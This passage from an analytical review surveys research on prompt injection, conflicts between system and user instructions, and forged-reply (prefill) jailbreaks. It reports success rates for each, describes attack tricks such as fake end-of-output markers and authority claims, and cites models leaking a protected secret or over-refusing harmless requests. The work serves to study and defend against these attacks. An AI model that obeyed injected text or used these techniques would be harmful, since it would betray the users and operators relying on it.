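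If instruction training had created the weakness, the base model should have complied less often, but it complied more often. This finding concerns one pair of small models, though, and commands typed by the user, not ones hidden in an email. Alibaba may also have put chat-like text into the pre-training of Qwen3, as Liu and colleagues suspect it did for Qwen2.5. And post-training teaches models both to follow instructions and to refuse them, so the first kind of training could have raised compliance while the second lowered it by more. Separating the two effects would require testing the model between the stages.

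Base models are also easy to misjudge. *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a 2026 blog post, describes an informal test in which models had to read security logs and raise the alarm. Eight log entries contained planted instructions to report that all was well. A compressed copy of the base model obeyed none of them, but its output was malformed even for harmless entries. At full precision, the same base model tried to comply with all eight, as did the instruction-tuned version, and the author withdrew the original interpretation that the base model was resistant. Later testing also weakened the post's claim that vulnerability rises linearly with the ability to follow instructions. Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the more capable models tested, flagged four of the eight injections as threats.

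*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports the same problem in 5,200 runs on web pages containing injections. Attacks seldom worked when models read a page's raw code, but in many of these runs the model had failed before producing any usable output. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model resists injection unless the model can also complete its ordinary task.

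### Size and instruction training

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, including those of a winning entry on prompt injection. The entry's prompts tell the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. Each prompt then gives several worked examples, followed by a sentence that is itself a command. The correct continuation is to copy out that sentence. The score is the loss, −log P of the correct continuation, so a higher number is worse.

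The smallest models had a high loss because they could not do the task at all. The loss fell until training had used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then rose again in every series of models. Most of these series were base models, so better text prediction was enough to produce the rise. Among large models, the two series with the highest losses had further training, one on highly rated outputs and the other with reinforcement learning from human feedback. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had begun to follow the injected commands.

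That interpretation is plausible, but the higher loss shows only that the correct word had become less likely, which also happens when a model grows more confident in the same mistake. The Anthropic models trained with reinforcement learning were also tested without the dialogue format used in their training. The curve can't be extended to today's far larger models, either. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered at larger sizes on six of the contest's eleven tasks, although performance on the injection task had been moving in the opposite direction, from better to worse.

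Newer comparisons give conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the most capable of three Llama chat models was the most vulnerable on every benchmark. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results and found that larger Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to attack. In one setting, however, 99.9% of attacks on the smallest Qwen 3 model succeeded, a higher rate than for any larger Qwen 3 model. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 was 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and 42.5% for a compressed model with 14 billion. The rate was 27.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which did the ordinary task about equally well.

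Newer models are not reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, found that injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The rate was also 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but its success at the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so even failed injections did harm.

A model has to understand a command before it can carry it out, which would explain why vulnerability rises at first. The large differences between models of similar size suggest that the developer's training recipe matters more after that point. If so, training can change how strongly a command counts as evidence, and the continuation account must also allow for this.

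### Post-trained models without chat tags

Someone with direct access to a chat model can leave out the chat template and have it continue plain text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line request for a poem about cats without the template, it closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then wrote the metadata found at the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code and text, instead of a poem. Such a file was apparently the most likely document to contain that request. This is the same kind of behaviour as GPT-3's list of requests, despite years of progress in post-training. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, untagged completions from post-trained models usually look much like those of base models, though they give no figures.

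The missing poem does not show that Opus 4.6 works this way when the tags are present, because post-training could have built a different process that the tags trigger. A more telling example comes from a chat in which the user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder for text to be filled in later. The model replied with the rest of a Python script for calling Anthropic's models. Such scripts contain the labels "Human" and "Assistant", which Anthropic's standard format also uses to mark turns, so the whole conversation could look like code.

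In that case, a single word outweighed the evidence that this was a chat. No attacker was involved, and no other character took the assistant's place. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that chat models told to repeat a word many times can eventually drift into text resembling their pre-training data. If the strong reading of the continuation account is right, we should expect such lapses. They may be rarer in formats that use reserved tokens as role tags, because those tokens do not normally occur in scripts.

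Another experiment in the same post is harder to explain as pure prediction. The model has to continue a user's message rather than reply to it. The message assigns one task to heads and another to tails, then stops just before giving the result of a coin flip. In one version, heads means working out the odds of a dice roll and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Although a coin is equally likely to land either way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

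Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 prompts, pairing five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose with five that it tends to avoid. Each pair appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped to rule out a simple habit of writing "heads". Sonnet 4.5 still gave much higher probabilities to the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model was typically close to 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions of the user's words, even though it mainly trains the assistant's replies.

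The effect also extends to text with no speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an untagged document that was presented as instructions for making anthrax and stopped at the second step. The model always changed the subject. An attacker who removes the chat format does not necessarily remove the effects of safety training, at least for extremely harmful material.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model as a whole may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would want, or the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, which they call "persona leakage". In the second explanation, the model still continues text, but its predictions about which documents are likely have changed. All of these explanations contradict the view that a post-trained model simply predicts pre-training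 text until an assistant tag appears.

Models still predict text after post-training, but post-training also changes their predictions well beyond the assistant's turn. This complicates the test of the strong reading, because the test uses the base model's probabilities to measure how plausible an unwanted reply is. In the coin-flip experiment, the base model's probabilities would have been a poor estimate of Sonnet 4.5's, even for a single word that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

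## Tests in which system and user instructions conflict

A direct way to test whether a model obeys roles is to give it conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message. If the model ranks instructions by their source, it should follow the system prompt whatever the two instructions are. If the role tag is one cue among several, which instruction it follows should also depend on their wording, their position and how common each kind of reply is.

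### How OpenAI trained models on the hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they had a language model write a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They placed these parts in messages of different rank and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to ignore the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

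In tasks such as translation, a model should treat an instruction inside the text as part of the text to translate. To get correct replies, Wallace and colleagues gave a model the injected text along with a temporary system prompt telling it to treat embedded instructions as data. They discarded the examples in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway, then trained on the rest without the temporary prompt. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and placed its injections in search results. On the continuation account, training on all these examples should make a model less likely to predict that the assistant will obey a command in low-ranking text.

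The comparison model had the same general training without the hierarchy examples. Training on the hierarchy improved resistance in every main test, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the system prompt. Resistance also rose by up to 34% for attacks that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. They concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy, but a model that had only learned to resist anything resembling an attack would improve in the same way. According to the paper's appendix, the jailbreak tests put the jailbreaks in the system message, where ranking sources would not by itself lead a model to resist them.

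The model's mistakes also suggest wariness. It followed most harmless instructions almost as often as the comparison model did, but refused too often on two tests, one of innocent questions about the system prompt, such as whether the assistant had a browser, and one of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

OpenAI has long since replaced that model. In March 2026 its researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues published *IH-Challenge*, a dataset for training models on the hierarchy with reinforcement learning. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026), each example has a protected high-ranking instruction, a blank in a later, lower-ranking message for the attacker to fill, and a grader that decides whether the attack succeeded. The developer therefore doesn't have to supply ideal replies for the model to imitate, and the attacks can change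 as the model improves. The model could still learn to refuse too much, because refusing everything also avoids violating many of the protected instructions.

### One harmless conflict

Suppose the system prompt requires replies only in English, and the user asks for a blog post entirely in French. Neither instruction is harmful, so refusals learned in safety training should not affect the result, and a simple program can check the reply's language. The experimenter then repeats the test with the languages swapped. A model that follows roles passes both tests. One that always writes English passes only the first, and one that always obeys the latest instruction fails both.

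Two controls are necessary. The experimenter gives each instruction alone, to check that the model can follow it, and then puts both in a single user message, to see which one the model follows when neither has a higher rank.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, built 1,200 tests this way from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of conflicting instructions. Besides language, the pairs concerned capital letters, length in words, number of sentences and the use of certain keywords. Given only one instruction, the six models, all from 2024, followed it 75–91% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt in between 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies, averaged over several versions of the test. GPT-4o did so in 40.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 29.9%. The highest single result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on short prompts with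 an added instruction to always follow the system's constraint.

When both instructions were in the user's message, all six models also tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, to write ten or more sentences rather than fewer than five, and to leave the keywords out. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models tended towards lowercase because most of their training text is lowercase. The continuation account would predict this. Other tendencies differed between models. Qwen2.5 7B strongly tended towards short answers and Llama 3.1 8B towards long ones, so pre-training text in general cannot explain all of these tendencies.

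In a further experiment, the researchers added a rule about which instruction had priority and explicitly marked the constraints. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate of obeying the priority instruction rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when the rule was in the system prompt, and to 79.7% when it was in the user's message. The rule also worked better in the user's message for the other five models, slightly in some and clearly in others. The rule therefore did not have to be in the system prompt to have a large effect.

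### Bosses, experts and majorities

Geng and colleagues also tested authority without separate message roles. They put both instructions in a single user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. Other versions attributed them to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to over 90% of surveyed professionals and a single participant. The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed only the instruction from the system prompt or, in these tests, from the more authoritative source.

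| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

Every social framing produced a higher figure than the system and user roles did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because models learn about social authority in pre-training. In novels, news reports and office emails, people often do what the boss wants and give more weight to a scientific journal than to a blog. Developers introduce the distinction between system and user only in post-training. If models still rely on what they learned from ordinary documents, "the CEO requires" could be stronger evidence about what comes next than a system tag.

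The numbers support this less firmly than they seem. In the social tests, each instruction came from the authoritative source half the time, and the researchers also varied the order. A model that ignored the sources would obey the CEO as often as the intern, and could score anything up to 50%, depending on how many replies satisfied neither instruction. So Qwen's 34.2% doesn't prove that it deferred to the CEO. All three figures for GPT-4o mini are above 50%, as is Claude's 53.2% for the majority, so these show an effect. In the system and user test, by contrast, the lower-ranking instruction always came last, right next to the task. Qwen's 10.1% may be due as much to this placement as to the weakness of the system role.

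Another experiment suggests that credentials alone have little influence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gave models a partner and varied the partner's status. Describing the partner's qualifications and experience produced a difference of only 6% between high and low status, which could easily be chance. Stating whose judgement takes precedence produced a difference of 35%. The paper concludes that models respond mainly to explicit instructions about whom to follow, and much less to the cues from which people infer status. The priority rule in *Control Illusion* also had a strong effect, which is why an attacker might state in an email who is in charge.

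### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples that covered language tasks, password protection and tool use as well as formatting. They gave each task in three forms: as a single message, divided between roles without a conflict, and with a conflicting lower-ranked instruction. The single-message form measures a model's basic ability to do the task.

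| Model | Single message | Roles, no conflict | Roles, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The scores are out of 100. Llama 3.1 70B was the best of these models at the tasks but the worst at resolving conflicts, so a model that follows instructions well may still follow the wrong one when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead to the training that Wallace and colleagues described. In most of the errors, the model obeyed only the lower-ranking instruction, but some models tried to satisfy both. When the system prompt asked for the verbs in a text and the user asked for a Spanish translation, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

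The tone of an instruction affected the result, although tone has no bearing on rank. In text-generation tasks, the models averaged 50.6 when the high-ranking instruction was strict and the conflicting one mild, and 10.4 when the tones were reversed. Explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt hardly helped. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 14.0 to 17.1. The priority rule in *Control Illusion* probably worked better because it came with marks on the particular constraints, so the model had less to work out.

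Performance also depended on how recent the conflicting message was. In two-turn conversations, it averaged 79.6 with no conflict and fell to 59.5 as more of the earlier turn conflicted with the system prompt. It fell to 17.7 when the user's latest message conflicted too. Instruction training may explain this, because it normally teaches a model to go along when users change their minds.

By 2026 the best models had improved greatly. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of models from ten developers, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The benchmark has 2,323 conflicts, either between the system prompt and the user or between the user and text returned by a tool. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning followed the higher-ranking instruction 97.8% of the time overall, Claude Opus 4.7 97.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 96.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted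 every injection in tool output in all five runs.

These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 70.0 on *IHEval* because the tasks and scoring differ. In 2026, Kariyappa and Suh reused the *IHEval* safety conflicts, which allows a closer comparison. Google's openly released Gemma 4 31B remained highly compliant, even in conversations longer than those in the original test. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had scored only about 25 on the same conflicts in 2024.

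Progress has been uneven. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, Qwen3 235B followed the system prompt in 60.4% of conflicts between it and the user, but followed the user in only 5.4% of conflicts between the user and tool output. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 71.1% and 33.7%, and the averages across all 32 configurations were 84.6% and 69.6%. The models passed at least 96% of the control tests, which contained no conflict, so lack of ability explains little of the gap.

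In *IH-BENCHMARK*, how often models resisted tool instructions depended heavily on what the instructions asked for. Models resisted 94.0% of the time when a support ticket told the assistant to close other customers' tickets, but only 45.9% of the time when a tool's output asked for a reply in another language. If models ignored tool instructions because of their rank, the content of the request would not matter, so the difference suggests that much of the resistance depends on whether a request seems harmful rather than on who made it. McCauley and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the requested actions overlap with behaviour that developers train against for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and resisted both kinds of request every time.

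Compliance with the hierarchy also depended on how the injection was presented. It averaged 75.4% when the injected instruction followed the tool's ordinary output with nothing added. Adding characters that imitated the end of the output reduced this to 69.6%. When the injection also acknowledged the real content and asked the model to pause its task, compliance fell to 64.0%. For Grok 4.20 with reasoning, however, compliance rose from 50.6% with the plain version to 77.2% with the most elaborate one, perhaps because the additions made the attack easier to recognise.

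Warnings in the system prompt also worked unevenly. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted about 31% of injections in tool output. With a detailed warning about prompt injection, Grok resisted 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. A system prompt can evidently affect one model strongly and another hardly at all, which points to differences in post-training.

### What a system prompt changes

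A system prompt that makes a model refuse more attacks may have improved its judgement, or may only have made it readier to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The method converts each share to a position z on the standard normal curve and calculates

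d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals distinguish better between safe and unsafe requests. A lower c means the model refuses both kinds more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity and in three wordings. Some prompts told the model to prioritise answering, and others told it to prioritise refusing, asking for clarification or following higher-ranking instructions. Average response bias (c), which is higher when a model leans towards answering, was 0.553 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.302 with prompts that encouraged refusal. Every model's c shifted in the same direction. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c that other factors did not explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′, which measures how well a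 model tells the requests apart. Clearer prompts made models refuse more but did not reliably improve d′.

With d′ fixed at an illustrative 2.35, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the refusal rate from 73% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones.

This resembles how a system prompt works in the mixture formula, where it changes the starting odds of a type of reply without changing the strength of later evidence. But a model that obeys orders would also refuse more when told to, so the result does not show whether the model treats the system prompt as an order or as context. The analysis also does not test conflicts between roles, since it covers safe and harmful requests from users. The estimates for the newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are rough because each received only 28–30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open models.

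### Role, position and type of task

A model can pass a conflict test without having learned roles. In most training data, the system prompt comes first and contains a task, and the user's text follows with material to work on. A model could therefore respond correctly to such data by learning to obey whatever came first, or whatever looked like a task.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested for such shortcuts by fine-tuning models to tell system text from user text and then changing features that should not matter. The models had learned to identify instructions by the type of task and by closeness to the beginning of the input. When other text pushed the real instruction further from the beginning, they followed it less reliably. Adding training examples that broke a shortcut helped, but each addition fixed only one weakness. Changing the position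 numbers that the model receives with each token, so that they marked the boundary between roles more clearly, reduced the reliance on shortcuts. Later defences similarly add a signal to every token to mark its source.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure that does not need a contradiction. They insert a small extra request, called a probe, either beside the main instruction or inside the data. Each probe has an answer that a program can look for in the reply. The score is

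separation = (probes answered beside the instruction but not in the data) / (probes answered beside the instruction)

A model scores 1 if it treats everything in the data as data, and 0 if it answers probes wherever they appear. The score excludes probes that the model could not or would not answer anyway, so failing to answer them does not count as resistance. None of the models tested separated instructions from data well, and GPT-4 scored lower than the less capable GPT-3.5.

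*IHEval* uses questions from this work as injections in tool output. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 62.5 on that task, Llama 3.1 70B scored 14.0, and GPT-4o mini scored 0. A question inserted into a document contradicts nothing and does no harm, so its source is almost the only reason for a model not to answer it.

A fixed line between instructions and data can be hard to apply because the right way to treat a piece of text may depend on what the user asked for. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company's next model will come out. An assistant asked to summarize new emails should only report the question, but one asked to answer them needs to reply, and a system prompt forbidding the disclosure of project details then becomes relevant. Dana's request for a confirmation would likewise become something to act on if the user had asked the assistant to deal with the morning's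 mail. So a low separation score may sometimes reflect a habit that is useful in other tasks.

### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

A reply in French that should have been in English fits both the role confusion account and the continuation account. The model may have misclassified the user's request as the system's, or it may have classified it correctly and still written French because assistants usually do what the latest message asks.

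Models occasionally mention the conflict in their replies, but this does not guarantee that they resolve it correctly. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B mentioned the conflict in 20.3% of its replies, and 37.7% of those replies followed only the user's instruction. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of its replies. Almost none of those followed only the user's instruction, though about half satisfied neither instruction. Most replies did not mention the conflict, which leaves open whether the model had detected it.

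Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which Kariyappa and Suh used to divide failures into three stages. The model may overlook or misstate the relevant instruction, resolve the conflict wrongly, or resolve it correctly and then break the rule in its answer. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts from *IHEval*, inserting zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting message.

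In the formatting conflicts, longer conversations produced more failures, and in Gemma and Qwen a growing share of these came from overlooking the system's instruction. In the safety conflicts, Qwen's failures came mainly from resolving the conflict wrongly, while Claude's mostly occurred in the last stage. In one such last-stage failure, the system prompt contained a secret code that the model must not reveal, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must stay out of the answer, but then included it.

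The classification does not separate misperceived roles from disobedience, because the category of wrongly resolved conflicts includes both cases in which the model attributes an instruction to the wrong source and cases in which it identifies the source correctly but ranks the instructions wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh treat the written reasoning as evidence of what the model computes, not as a complete record.

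In one experiment, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the last message asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. But when a further message asked whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, the model answered correctly almost every time, at every conversation length tested.

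The system prompt stayed at the start of the input throughout, so a model that used the shortcut of obeying whatever comes first would not be expected to show this decline. The continuation account allows two opposite predictions. If the inserted replies were in English, as seems likely, they were evidence that the next reply would be too. But they were also eight more examples of an assistant doing what the user had just asked. The second kind of evidence may have outweighed the first, but showing this would require an experiment that varied them separately.

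Kariyappa and Suh then used the model's ability to detect conflicts as a defence. In one version, a second copy of the model checks the input for conflicts and adds a warning if it finds one. In another, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if necessary. The review reduced failures in the formatting conflicts by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In a test using examples from *IH-Challenge*, where an attacker revised its messages after each failure, the input check reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the check had detected the conflict and added a warning, but the model obeyed the attacker anyway.

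This is good evidence that models can disobey the hierarchy even when they are able to recognise a conflict. It is weaker evidence about what happens in an ordinary reply, because asking about a conflict may prompt the model to compute something it otherwise would not have. Measurements inside the model can help. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found that conflicts between system and user produced a stronger internal conflict signal than conflicts between social authorities, but that models consistently resolved only the social ones.

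## Experiments that set continuation against refusal

An experimenter can set a model's safety training against its habit of continuing text by writing the first words of its reply. The software places this forged opening, which is a few words of agreement or the start of a harmful answer, after the assistant tag, and the model generates the rest. The request is as harmful as before, so safety training still favours a refusal. But compliance is now the more natural continuation, because people who have begun an explanation seldom break off to say that they can't give one. In the mixture formula, the forged opening adds weight to documents in which the assistant complies.

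The probability of a harmful reply is a product of two factors:

P(harmful reply | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making compliant openings rare. Suppose it lowers the chance of a compliant opening from 70% to 1%, but a model that has made such an opening still goes on to a harmful answer 90% of the time. The model then gives harmful answers to only 0.9% of requests and does well in ordinary safety tests, but anyone who can supply the opening still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

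### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that two open chat models came close to this pattern. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, in base and chat versions, on 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

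The researchers then made the base models start their replies with one of five refusal phrases. Without these phrases, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as those of the chat models. Even the least effective phrase lowered the rates to 16.4% and 14.1%.

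The base models had received no safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text that the rest of a refusal follows its beginning. The continuation account predicts this, but the persona account can also explain it, since a speaker who opens with an apology is probably the sort who declines.

To find out where in a reply post-training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues wrote out a harmful answer to each request with the help of a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed each answer, one token at a time, to a chat model and its base model and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

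D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

Here P is the chat model's distribution and Q the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave the first a 99% probability while the base model gave it 1%, the divergence would be about 4.5. If the probabilities were 60% and 55% instead, it would be about 0.005. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the harmful answer than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next words much as the base models did.

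Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts to give dangerous instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal gives the grader almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

Researchers exploited this gap by forging the opening of the model's answer. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never gave a harmful answer to the plain requests, but it did so 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of one. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, then levelled off at 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so even a long forged opening did not guarantee a harmful answer.

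Two other weaknesses fit the same explanation. If an attacker samples tokens more randomly than usual and tries many times, the model will sometimes miss its usual refusal opening by chance. Such attacks succeeded 54.9% of the time on the same requests. Fine-tuning Llama's chat version on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. It changed the probabilities of the first few tokens more than those of later tokens.

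In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, with a much larger penalty on the first five tokens than on later ones. The same kind of harmful fine-tuning then produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The model could still learn harmless tasks, scoring 50.1 on summarising dialogues with the penalty and 51.7 without it. The penalty also prevented most of the accidental loss of safety that this harmless training caused.

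### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed fixing this by training the model on replies that no person would naturally write. They used 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, as in ordinary safety training. The other half of the time, the reply began with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched to the refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original replies, to preserve its behaviour elsewhere.

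| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forged opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forged opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| More random sampling | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimised meaningless string | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The repaired model was about as useful as the original. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.8% for the original. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

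On the continuation account, the repair shows how easily training can change which continuations are likely. A small set of artificial examples made refusal the usual outcome after a half-finished answer, although such refusals are very rare in ordinary text. But the forged openings in the test closely resembled those in the training data, and none was longer than the training had covered, so the smaller improvement against optimised strings is probably a better guide to how the repair would perform against an attack it was not built for.

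*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages has effects further into a reply than standard direct preference optimisation does. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe replies, it suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, averaged over three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. Models trained in stages also resisted forged openings better.

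A model's internal activity may indicate that an answer is harmful even while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that reinserted the assistant tag's tokens partway through a reply. The model's internal activity at these tokens separated harmful from harmless replies much more clearly than its activity at the reply's own last token, and the separation became clearer further into the reply. Any special token from the tag, or even the word "assistant" alone, separated them far better than a line break did.

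Post-training may have linked the judgement of harm to the position just after the assistant tag, where refusals normally start. In that case, the tag does more than label the speaker, and a model that continues a harmful answer may not be using information it already has.

### Restrictions on prefilled replies

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can forge the opening of the model's reply, because they control the whole token sequence. Some companies also offered this as a feature called prefilling. Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing data formats and keeping a character consistent in role play. By 2024, Qi and colleagues had pointed out that attackers could use the same feature.

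Laravel News, a site for web developers, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 returns an error when a request contains a prefilled reply. Developers who need a particular format have to use structured outputs or system prompt instructions instead. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic confirmed that outside users generally cannot prefill part of a reply on Opus 4.6 or any newer model, but gave no reason. Anthropic has also begun to check that reasoning sent back to the model arrives with the same surrounding messages as when the model produced it. If the messages don't match, the request returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed.

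Restricting access protects users of the hosted product but doesn't make the model more resistant. According to the same system card, Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models, and it more readily continues text that depicts it as having begun to misbehave on its own initiative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks than Sonnet 4.6, although most of the alignment measures improved. Two years after Qi and colleagues published their repair, general progress in safety training had not reliably made models more resistant to forged openings.

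Some models can detect text in their own turn that they did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, one of which the model consistently preferred, and inserted text favouring the other into its turn. When prompted to report such tampering, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the tampering.

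A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model reported the text as foreign, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A model can therefore resist a forged opening without showing any sign that it recognised the forgery. In these cases, the model's preferences outweighed the pull towards consistency with the preceding text. In longer records of coding work, whether models disowned the inserted turns depended strongly on hidden formatting details and on whether the task had succeeded, so they do not yet disown inserted text reliably.

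### One cue on either side of the boundary

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked inside Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for the parts that favour continuation and the parts that favour refusal. They added a short cue to harmful requests, consisting of a phrase of agreement and the start of a numbered guide. They placed the cue either at the end of the user's message or after it, as the opening of the assistant's reply. Moving the same words into the reply sharply raised the attack success rate in both models, on three sets of harmful requests.

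The models clearly did not treat the text as one undivided stretch. A strict version of the continuation account can explain this, because in a transcript the assistant's own words are much better evidence of what it will do next than the user's words are. But moving the cue both changed its apparent author and left the model in the middle of a sentence, with no tag between the cue and the reply. Testing a complete sentence of agreement would help separate the effect of authorship from that of grammar.

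Even an unfinished sentence did not always make the model comply. With the cue in the assistant's turn, attacks on Llama succeeded for 16.0% of the requests in AdvBench, the largest of the three test sets. In some of the published examples, the model abandoned the sentence and refused. In another, Llama finished the sentence, but its first point was a warning that the plan was unethical. That reply continues the text naturally and also refuses the request, so continuation and refusal do not always conflict.

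Deng and colleagues traced the behaviour to attention heads. Each layer of a model has several heads that run in parallel. They differ in which earlier tokens they draw information from and what they pass on. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all.

To find the heads that mattered, the researchers used path patching, a technique that copies the activity of a single head from one run of a model into another. The clean run had the cue in the user's message and the jailbreak run had it in the reply. If copying one head's activity changes the output a lot, that head probably carries information responsible for the difference. They scored each head by

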